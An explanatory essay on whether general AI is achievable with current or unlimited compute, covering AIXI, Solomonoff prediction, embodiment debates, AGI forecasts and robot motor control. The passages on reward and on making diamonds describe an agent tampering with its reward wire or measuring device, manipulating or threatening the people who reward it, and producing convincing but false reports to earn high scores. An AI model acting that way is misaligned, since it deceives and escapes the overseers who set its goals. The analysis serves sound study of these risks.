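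Even the thousandfold increase would be hard to obtain. Five companies owned 71 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the leading laboratories. The largest data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that this record doubles every seven months, but a training run on all the chips would still have to synchronize hundreds of sites over connections far slower than those inside a building. The run would also lack enough text. With Chinchilla's ratio of twenty word-pieces per parameter, $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP requires about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ word-pieces, more than four times the 300 trillion assumed above.

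The same chips look far more powerful for running minds than for training them. At Carlsmith's central figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per brain, they match the computing power of 40 million brains, and even at $10^{17}$ they match 400,000. That is plenty of hardware for McCarthy's version of the existing-chips reading, in which somebody finds a much better program. The version that relies on today's methods holds only if general intelligence takes no more than about a thousandfold increase in training compute. That is only ten times the hundredfold increase that Sutskever said would not transform everything.

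## What unlimited computing power would leave unsolved

If computing power is unlimited, the claim that general intelligence could be built today requires only a procedure that researchers can already write down. The usual candidate is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, first described in 2000. AIXI is a formula that nobody will ever run exactly. But because it assumes unlimited compute, anything that is still hard for AIXI must be hard for some other reason.

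### How AIXI works

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a reinforcement learning agent in an unknown world. Each turn, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It aims for the highest total reward over a fixed number of future turns. Hutter assumes almost nothing about the world except that some computer program could generate what the agent experiences.

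AIXI isn't given the program that generates its environment, so it starts with all possible programs. Each program takes in a list of actions and outputs a list of observations and rewards. AIXI discards every program whose output differs from what has happened, and gives each of the others a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. This weighting is a precise version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A program's weight is also the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

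To predict what comes next, AIXI lets the surviving programs vote according to their weights. Write $a_{1:n}$ for the actions in the first $n$ turns and $e_{1:n}$ for the observations and rewards that follow them. The programs $q$ that answer those actions with exactly that experience have a combined weight of

$$W_n = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:n}) = e_{1:n}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

To choose an action in turn $t$, AIXI looks ahead to some later turn $T$ and picks the action with the highest expected reward:

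$$\text{best } a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t}\, \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_T} \sum_{e_T} \Big( \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \Big)\, W_T$$

$r_k$ is the reward in turn $k$, so the round brackets contain the total reward in one possible future. $W_T$ is the combined weight of all programs that reproduce the past and then generate that future. The sums average over what the world might do at each turn, and the maxima that alternate with them reflect the assumption that the agent will then choose its best action.

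Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the agent has pressed the left one three times and received a reward of 1 each time. Suppose also that only two programs, both unrealistically short, fit this history. In both programs, the left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives nothing in the 10-bit program and 3 in the 12-bit program. The programs' weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of four to one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

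If the agent has one press left, the right button is worth only $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ on average, so it presses the left one. If it has ten presses left, always pressing the left button would earn 10. Trying the right button once and then staying with the better one would earn, on average,

$$0.8 \times (0 + 9 \times 1) + 0.2 \times (10 \times 3) = 13.2,$$

so the agent tries the right button, and the result eliminates one of the two programs. Hutter didn't have to add curiosity to AIXI. It explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later.

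### How much experience AIXI needs

AIXI predicts with a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose that a program of $K$ bits completely determines a sequence of bits. Whenever the programs' weighted vote gets the next bit wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and they drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after $n$ mistakes at most $2^{-n}$ is left. But the program that determines the sequence never drops out, and its weight is $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

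Solomonoff proved a similar result for worlds that involve chance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability that the next bit is 0, $\xi_t$ is the predictor's estimate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The bound holds up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

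If the shortest description of the world took a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text, the total squared error would be at most about 347,000. The predictor could then be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 35 million times in total. By Moravec's figures, the human eye delivers that many pixels in three and a half seconds.

Nobody knows how long the shortest description of our world is, so the figure of a million bits is only an illustration. The bound also limits only how many mistakes occur, not when they occur. For example, a program that matches every observation so far but predicts that the sun won't rise on a particular future date can't be ruled out until that date.

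Still, this saves a great deal of data. Hutter gives the example of code-breaking. Anyone who can split a certain huge number into its two prime factors can read a message encrypted with RSA. Factoring the number would take far too long on a real computer, but a program that tries every possibility is very short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to decrypt the message.

But the bound applies only to prediction, and Hutter shows that no similar bound holds for an agent that has to act. In one example, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. If the agent cannot know which action leads where, no amount of computing power can help it choose.

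Another of his examples works like a combination lock. If one of $2^{20}$ combinations gives a reward, the right one can be described in about 20 bits. Someone who watched the lock being opened would have very little to learn, but an agent that has to find the combination may fail 1,048,575 times first, since each failure rules out only one combination. So only a spectator can use unlimited compute to reduce the experience it needs to roughly the length of the shortest description of the world.

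No agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable worlds with simpler worlds counting more. Legg and Hutter use this same average to measure intelligence, so AIXI is more or less by definition the most intelligent possible agent. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a specialised method may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI's advantage is certain only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

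### Versions that a computer can run

No computer, however large, can run AIXI. Running it would require identifying every program that runs forever without producing its next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. "Unlimited" computing power therefore has to mean infinite computing power, or AIXI has to be modified.

Hutter's modified version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per turn. It first checks every possible mathematical proof up to some length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate the reward their actions will bring. In each turn it runs all of these programs. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

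AIXI*tl* takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per turn, and checking the proofs at the start takes even more. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. The $10^{35}$ operations in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would be enough to run all programs of about 116 bits, or about 14 characters, for one step each. AIXI*tl* therefore doesn't help the scale-up reading, even with a trillion times more computing power.

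Hutter concludes that if any program can outperform human intelligence, AIXI*tl* can too, given enough time, as long as that program justifies its actions with provable estimates of reward. Nobody knows how to prove such estimates for a trained network with a trillion parameters, so AIXI*tl* might reject the sort of program that works best today. Hutter doubts that a program could act well with no justification for its actions, but he admits that turning a justification into a provable estimate could take unreasonably long.

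In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built a version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, again favouring simple models. Instead of examining every possible future, the agent sampled some at random and explored the promising ones more. With different settings, the same program learned to play noughts and crosses, find its way through small mazes and play a three-card poker game. It needed five million turns to play the poker game almost perfectly, which shows how much less efficiently AIXI learns without the full set of programs.

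The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the maze. Each turn, it received 16 bits of information about the walls next to it, any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost caught it. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

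The agent's score rose with both more experience and more search, as people who believe more compute is the answer would expect. It performed a simple version of the food-seeking task, but it only had to choose among four directions, and the programmers had already set the value of each event. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to handle real images or sound.

### Where the reward comes from

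Hutter says that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. Nobody has defined those problems precisely enough for a computer to search for the answer. AIXI also receives its reward as an input, so something outside the formula has to produce that number, as the programmers did for Pac-Man and the body does for an animal.

AIXI may also take control of whatever produces the reward. For example, a robot run by AIXI might have a food detector that sends the reward along a wire. The programs that describe the robot's surroundings most accurately will include the wire, and they will predict that a current from any other source brings just as much reward. AIXI's formula adds up rewards regardless of whether they come from food. If the robot can connect the wire to a battery, and doing so brings more reward over the turns AIXI looks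 ahead, AIXI will do it.

Hutter accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or tamper with the reward directly. When the reward depends on survival, he expects AIXI to avoid tampering, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. This is only partly reassuring, because people avoid drugs when they expect to be worse off later, and an agent that could take over its reward signal and then protect it would not have that reason to hold back.

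Even a simple search can get a high score in a way that nobody intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, gives an example in *MIRI's Approach*. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It scored well but would have been useless in another room.

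### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's theory, the agent, called AIXI, and the world are separate machines that exchange messages, and neither can access the other's working memory. A real robot's processor is part of the world, where it can overheat or be damaged in a fall. AIXI can't represent this situation correctly. Its hypotheses about the world are all computable programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

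*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Genewein and colleagues say this addresses the problem and also lets an agent consider other agents like itself. But an agent that knows it can be broken may still not know what will break it, and may have to find out by trying, as in the heaven and hell example.

Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, so it can't learn from the mistake. He concludes that an independent robot needs some built-in abilities to keep it running, and that these "may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals have reflexes and innate behaviour, and many also have a protected childhood. Computing power can't replace these, because before its first accident the robot has no experience of accidents to learn from.

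### The choice of programming language

The weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for prediction in the long run, because an interpreter of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages. A bad choice therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to $K$, and so to the limit on mistakes.

When an agent has to act, a bad choice of language can do permanent damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a 2015 example by Leike and Hutter called the dogmatic prior. They choose the language so that AIXI starts out almost certain that it will receive no reward for the rest of time if it ever departs from a particular policy.

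Suppose AIXI gives this hypothesis a probability of 99 percent, the policy earns 0.1 per turn, and the highest possible reward is 1. AIXI then expects at most 0.01 per turn from departing from the policy, so it never does. As long as it follows the policy, nothing it sees can count against the hypothesis. It could therefore follow the policy forever, even in a world where almost any other policy would earn more.

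Nobody would choose such a language on purpose, but this extreme example shows that the formula doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour unless the agent starts with reasonable expectations. Hutter's theory doesn't determine which ones are reasonable.

### Making diamonds

MIRI asks how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The computer has an internet connection and several robotic factories and laboratories. The goal is about as simple as a physical goal can be, since "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it doesn't matter what the computer takes apart to get the carbon.

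One approach is to build a device that measures diamond and sends the amount to AIXI as a reward. AIXI would have a strong incentive to tamper with the device, and a factory that can rearrange matter on a huge scale could presumably break into it. MIRI grants that the approach would work if the device were indestructible, and on that condition it counts even computer vision and conversation as problems that people know how to solve by brute force.

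The other approach is to leave out the reward, have the agent predict what would happen under each plan, and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. To do this, the agent has to find the diamond in its predictions. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that produce the right observations, with no labels showing which numbers in memory stand for carbon atoms. One program might store a list of atoms, while another might compute the same camera images from quantum fields without any list of atoms.

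The agent's understanding may also change. If it first models the world as atoms and then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, its definition of diamond refers to things no longer in its model. It needs a way to recognise diamond in the new model. When MIRI wrote about this problem, nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer with no practical limits.

The food-seeking task has the same difficulty. Coding the one-line English instruction "Find food and stay unharmed" would take more than one line, because the program would have to define "food" and "unharmed" in terms of whatever the agent can detect.

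### Learned concepts and goals in words

Practical systems seem to avoid much of this problem. A language model learns the concept of diamond from text and pictures, without anyone specifying where in the network the concept should be, and anyone can type a request that uses the word. The change from atoms to smaller particles also looks less serious for a system with limited computing power. Such a system can't model everything as quantum fields, so it has to keep its everyday concepts and use more detailed ones only when necessary, as chemists do.

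Developers train a language model by minimising a loss that also measures how many bits the text would take up if compressed with the model's help. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe training on Internet text as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and they think planning could be added to make a general agent. They say this gives some support to the idea that current methods can go far, but that the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

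Human text also makes it easier to avoid fatal mistakes. Hutter notes that if the agent receives useful information at the start, the limit on its prediction errors depends only on what that information leaves out. A model trained on text about batteries doesn't need to drain one to learn what happens. Its training text also covers computers, so it can represent itself as one. Because its initial expectations come from human writing, it is unlikely to get stuck with anything as strange as the dogmatic prior.

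The problem of rewards narrows much less. Words make a goal much easier to state, but a system can understand the word "diamond" without trying to make diamonds. Developers who want it to make them still train it with scores, and it may learn to produce whatever earns a high score, such as convincing reports about diamonds. More computing power would also make it better at producing those reports.

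All of these improvements depend on a record that people produced over thousands of years. Without that record, a computer with unlimited computing power would still have to learn about batteries by trial and error. So even in principle, compute is not the only thing that matters for an agent that has to act and can be destroyed.

### Whether the unlimited reading stands

Unlimited computing power would be enough for prediction, because Solomonoff's method would learn any computable pattern with about as few mistakes as possible. It would also be enough for an agent that acts, provided that the agent has a score it can't tamper with, can recover from its early mistakes, and starts with reasonable expectations. Such an agent would be generally intelligent by most definitions. Maudlin's objection about look-up tables is weaker against AIXI, which has to work out its answers from experience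 instead of having them stored in advance.

Unlimited computing power would also make Crystal Nights, Kokotajlo's plan to evolve creatures on a virtual planet, much more promising. Programmers could simulate as many planets as they liked, so it wouldn't matter if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ of them. They wouldn't have to write a reward function either, because creatures that failed to eat or avoid injury would leave no descendants. They would still have to write the simulation and find the intelligent creatures in it. The creatures would have whatever goals evolution gave them, which probably wouldn't include a task the programmers wanted done, such as making diamonds.

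General intelligence is therefore possible in principle with unlimited computing power. But nobody knows how to write a program that reliably pursues a simple physical goal the researchers choose, however powerful the computer.

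## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who did his best-known work at MIT, has argued since the mid-1980s that AI research started with the wrong problems. In his view, a program that plays chess or proves theorems skips the hard part of intelligence, which is getting around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to stay alive. A researcher who can't write a program that reliably pursues a simple physical goal may begin to suspect the same.

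Many of his colleagues disliked the idea. Brooks recalls in *Peer Review*, a blog post, that one referee called an early version of the argument "an extended, wandering complaint", and that he hung the rejections on his office door. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* finally published the paper, "Intelligence without Representation", in 1991. It tells of engineers in the 1890s who want to build a flying machine. A time machine puts them in the cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours, and when they get home they start work on seats and double-glazed windows. Brooks thought AI researchers were making the same mistake by copying the reasoning that people notice themselves doing without studying what makes it possible.

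### Brooks's argument from evolution

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) bases his argument on how long each stage of evolution took. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates 550 million years ago. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, writing less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge in the last few hundred years. Some of these dates are off, but correcting them wouldn't change the pattern. More than 99 percent of the time since the first vertebrates had passed before humans appeared. He concludes that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

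How long a step took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is, though. If the last step to human reasoning was an unlikely accident, hundreds of millions of years may have passed before it happened, and Brooks would have counted them as time spent on moving and sensing. But eyes and brains changed a great deal during those years, so the delay before a lucky accident can't account for all of that time.

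Brooks himself raises another objection, that evolution may have sped up because it had hit on symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start there. He answers that robots built around symbols worked worse than robots with direct links between sensing and moving. That was a good reason in 1990 not to write symbols for robots by hand, but it doesn't show how far a machine without a robot body can get with symbols. Language models start from the symbols that people have written down, and they have gone much further than either camp had by 1990.

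A better argument in the same paper is that the programmer does much of the difficult thinking before the program starts, by choosing how to describe the problem. In a standard exercise of the time, a program worked out how a monkey could reach some bananas. The programmer described the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what. A program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would have needed a different description. The argument applies less to a network that learns from camera images. It still partly applies to a language model, because a person who writes "the bananas are rotten" has already decided what matters about them.

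Brooks's robots needed very little computation. He built them in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could override the layers below. One robot, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. Its modules did not send messages to each other. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry each used a single chip with 256 logic gates to avoid obstacles and chase moving things.

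Brooks agreed with Moravec that sensing and moving are the hard part, but he didn't think the main shortage was computing power. He admitted that nothing guaranteed that simple behaviours would add up to complex ones, and he called his hypothesis empirical. His method led to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that had sold over 30 million units by 2020, but nobody has extended it to a machine that can hold a conversation.

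### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the shock that led to it. By the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed their tasks about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two chess computers among the world's hundred best players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

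Moravec's explanation, like Brooks's, is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

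The paradox therefore arises partly from comparing computers with people. Early computers seemed clever because people are so bad at arithmetic. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, says that a person doing arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire those neurons into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second, the person would outcompute the early computers a millionfold.

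How long ago an ability evolved doesn't fully explain how hard it is to program. Language is more recent than face recognition by any estimate, yet programs recognised faces reliably years before they could write a sensible page. Another explanation is that programmers can write rules for what people do deliberately, one step at a time, but not for what people do without noticing. Networks that learn from examples don't need such rules, so for them the difficulty depends more on which examples exist, and there are far more examples of language than of movement.

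Moravec (1984) also made a positive argument for bodies, claiming in *Robots That Rove* that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". Plants, sponges and clams stay in one place and show no sign of intelligence. Most molluscs are shellfish that hardly move, but squid and octopuses, which swim after their food, have large brains and excellent eyes. An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong move can kill it. This is a persuasive account of animals, but a program can meet new situations without moving.

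In a list of questions for Moravec, Gwern asks whether deep learning's success without a body invalidates Moravec's "core thesis" that human-level intelligence needs one. Moravec's essays mostly make a weaker claim. In 1984 he called mobile robots the most likely route to true AI, and in 1991 he expected robotics to bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool. He doubted that anyone could start with reasoning and build the rest of the mind from there, but admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be. The better question, from GPT-5.5 Pro's revised list, is whether he thought a body was necessary or only the practical route.

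Moravec expected reasoning programs to get tidy information about everyday objects from a simulator inside a robot, some time between 2030 and 2040. Language models are evidence against that route, because they got much of this information from the Web. They are a bigger problem for Brooks, who wrote that a system could be intelligent only if its representations were grounded in the physical world.

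### Is a body part of intelligence?

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean that a body is part of what intelligence is, that a mind can't acquire intelligence without one, or only that physical work requires one. Hardly anyone disputes the last claim.

The claim that a body is part of intelligence assumes that people do some of their thinking with their bodies and surroundings, not just their brains, and that whatever remained without these wouldn't be general intelligence. There is good evidence for the first assumption. According to Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain*, experienced Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen to find out how it will fit, which is faster than only imagining it. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients could still reason logically but made bad decisions after losing access to the bodily signals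 that normally guide choices.

Neither example gives much support to the second premise. The Tetris players needed only a screen and some buttons, which a program can have too. Damasio's patients had brain damage, but their bodies were mostly intact. Stephen Hawking continued to work as a physicist after losing the use of most of his body.

In a July 2026 paper, Bakshi states the embodiment constraint in this strong form, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, and calls the limits that a body imposes "constitutive" of intelligence. But Bakshi also writes that the strong claim "goes beyond the available evidence", which seems right. Defining general intelligence as requiring a body would make the claim true, but it wouldn't show what a machine without a body could do.

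### Is a body needed to acquire intelligence?

The claim that minds can develop only through bodily experience matters most for computing power. If it is true, a bigger computer isn't enough by itself, because someone also has to provide the experience, in the real world or in a very good simulation.

The argument assumes that concepts grow out of sensing and acting. Bakshi cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who trace "understanding" an idea back to grasping an object. The argument also assumes that nothing else can produce concepts. Bakshi supports this with the work of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

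Hawking grew up able to move, so his case can't test this. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles from early life, are a better test. Those with the intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided. Sieratzki and Woll reported in 2002 that these children, if anything, learned grammar early for their age. In a small later study, children with the most severe form, who answered by moving their eyes, did worse than healthy children at matching pictures. That result is hard to interpret because the disease may also affect the brain, and these children miss much of ordinary life.

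On this evidence, a child doesn't need to crawl, walk or handle many objects to learn a language. But these children can see, hear and feel, and other people carry them around. They also inherit a brain that evolved to control a body. Their cases count against the view that a mind needs a lot of movement, but not against the view that it needs senses or an evolved starting point.

Studies of blind people test whether someone can learn the meaning of a word without the matching sense. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child called Kelli. When they told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they told her she could look, she explored it carefully with her hands. She had given "look" a meaning based on her own body, which fits the first premise. But in 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth distinguish "peek"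 from "stare", and "glow" from "sparkle", in nearly the same way as sighted people. Nobody can learn what sparkling is by touch, so the blind adults must have learned it mostly from what other people say.

Language models have no bodies or childhoods. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked several GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes, and the ratings correlated strongly with people's. They also reproduced the colour wheel, although the models may have learned it from descriptions in their training text. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings matched people's well on features unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory features, and least well on features to do with movement, such as how much a word's meaning involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images did better on visual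 features.

So text carries much more about the senses than Harnad's dictionary suggests, but less about movement. These models are now old, and rating how much a word involves the hands is only a small part of knowing how to use hands. Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body can also fairly object that people with bodies wrote the text. That objection supports a different claim, that somebody needed a body for the knowledge to exist. The machine that learns from the text may not need one.

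Bakshi objects that robots trained this way acquire their concepts in the wrong order. The new vision-language-action models are networks trained on images, text and robot recordings to output robot movements. They get most of their concepts from the Internet and learn to control a body afterwards, whereas a child does the reverse. Learning in a different order needn't lead to a worse result, though. Bakshi takes the moderate position that a body provides some cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. The results on movement words give that some support.

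### A body only for physical work

People who think a body is needed only for physical work must assume that a machine can learn everything else through text, images and software. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni took a similar view in his reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments there cost much less.

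Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of his approach. An agent is situated if it deals directly with a world that affects what it does next, and embodied if it has a physical body. Etzioni's agents are situated but not embodied. So are today's programming assistants, which run a command, read the error message and try something else. Much of what Brooks found missing in the AI of his day was contact with a world that responds to an agent's actions, and software can provide some of that. It provides less of the danger that Moravec thought important, because a program can usually restore a file, while a robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again.

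The word "only" is too strong. A chemist mostly reads and thinks, but somebody has to run the reactions, and an experienced chemist notices things at the bench that nobody writes down.

### What the choice does to forecasts

Forecasters have to decide whether general intelligence includes physical tasks, and two Metaculus questions define it differently. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, which doesn't need robotic abilities, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", which does.

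The two questions differ in many ways besides the robotics requirement, so the four years between them shouldn't be read as the time it will take to add a body. The weakly general system has to do tasks that Metaculus (2023) describes as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". It must pass a fairly easy Turing test, score well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The general system's tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can do, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine, and do well on a broad set of exam questions and on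 programming problems. It must also assemble a model of a Ferrari 312 T4, which is how Forecasting AI Futures summarises the robotics requirement.

Some of these conditions have little to do with ability. The weakly general system may have no more than a handful of SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on the whole Web has almost certainly seen more, so it could fail this condition even with a perfect score. The outcome also depends on people's judgment. Under the rules of Metaculus' weakly general question, formerly titled *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a confident, credible statement by the developers can be enough, and the question's author and two AI experts settle any dispute by majority vote.

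The gap between the two dates has also shrunk. At the end of October 2025, the median in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027, and the median for the general system was June 2033. Over the next nine months, the weakly general date moved ten months later, while the general date moved eight months earlier. If forecasters were adding a fixed delay for robotics, the two dates would have moved together.

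Forecasters on Metaculus expect a system to pass the test without robotics years before one passes the test that requires it. Someone who thinks a mind needs a body to become intelligent should expect capable robots first, or at least at the same time. They could reply that the easier test doesn't measure general intelligence, a reasonable objection to a test that includes one video game and one school exam.

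*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the latest date, even though it leaves out most physical work. Its target is a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

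The 2050 date is about seventeen years after the Metaculus date for a system that has to build a model car. Matching the best tenth of professionals in every such occupation is a far higher standard than passing a few tests, and the institute also asks different people. The 2050 date understates the difference because it assumes that the system arrives this century. For an expert who gives that an 80 percent chance, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the chance assuming arrival this century reaches $0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5$ percent, which happens after 2050.

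## Motor control

Building a model car takes motor control, the continuous choice of forces and movements that makes a body do what its owner intends. Many robots can now walk over rough ground, and a few can do backflips, but most would struggle to pick up an unfamiliar cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. Engineers use different methods to teach robots to walk and to handle objects, and extra computing power has so far helped walking much more than handling.

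### Why a cup is hard to pick up

Suppose a robot has to lift a cup of coffee off a table. An arm can move in seven independent ways and a human-like hand in about twenty more. If the robot had only ten settings for each, it would have $10^{27}$ combinations to choose from at every moment. Most robots simplify the problem with a gripper that has two parallel fingers and only opens and closes.

The forces change abruptly when the fingers touch the cup. If the gripper and the cup together have a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, closing the fingers one millimetre too far adds a force equal to the weight of ten kilograms. If they close too little, the cup slips. Each of the two fingers has to press with a force $N$ such that

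$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $m$ is the mass of the cup, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup. A full cup of 0.4 kilograms needs about 4 newtons from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, but about 10 newtons if the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2. A paper cup might buckle at the higher force. The robot can't see how slippery a cup is or how much coffee is inside, and both differ from one cup to the next.

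The robot also has to react in time. An object that slips free falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 20 centimetres in a fifth ($\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$). People begin to tighten their grip less than a tenth of a second after something starts to slip. A robot's camera, computer and motors each add a delay, so a robot that relies on its camera to notice the slip may well react too late.

### Learning to walk in simulation

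To teach a robot to walk, engineers first write a simulated copy of it, with the mass of each part, the strength of each motor and the laws of mechanics. A policy controls the copy. About fifty times a second, it takes in the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the requested direction, and outputs a target angle $q^*$ for each joint. A simple formula then sets the turning force of each motor:

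$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot.

The reward function gives points for moving at the requested speed and takes points away for falls, jerky movements and wasted energy. At first the simulated robot falls over almost immediately, but reinforcement learning gradually makes the actions that kept it upright more likely. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia took twenty minutes to train a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground, by running about 4,000 simulated copies at once on a single graphics card. Even if each copy moved only at real speed, together they would have had nearly two months of practice.

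A policy that has practised in only one simulation often fails on the real robot, because the simulation is slightly wrong about friction or the motors. Engineers deal with this by making the simulation wrong in many different ways. For each attempt, the program draws a new set of physical properties $\varphi$, such as the friction of the ground, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors. It may also push the robot at random. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over all these variations:

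$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\!\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\varphi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\right]$$

If the training simulations vary widely enough, the real world falls within their range. Many policies also receive a record of the last few moments, which can show, for example, that the ground is slippery. Engineers then copy the network to the real robot, usually without further training. Researchers have used similar methods on simulated animals, including flies.

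Developers training a robot to walk don't run out of data, because a bigger computer can simulate more attempts on more kinds of ground. The finished network needs very little compute. A typical one has 300,000 parameters and performs about 600,000 operations fifty times a second, or $3 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s, which a home computer of the late 1990s could manage. McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough, and that people just didn't know the program, is therefore roughly true of walking if applied to computers from twenty years later. But finding that program took a great many simulated attempts, which those computers couldn't have run in any reasonable time.

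### Why handling is harder to simulate

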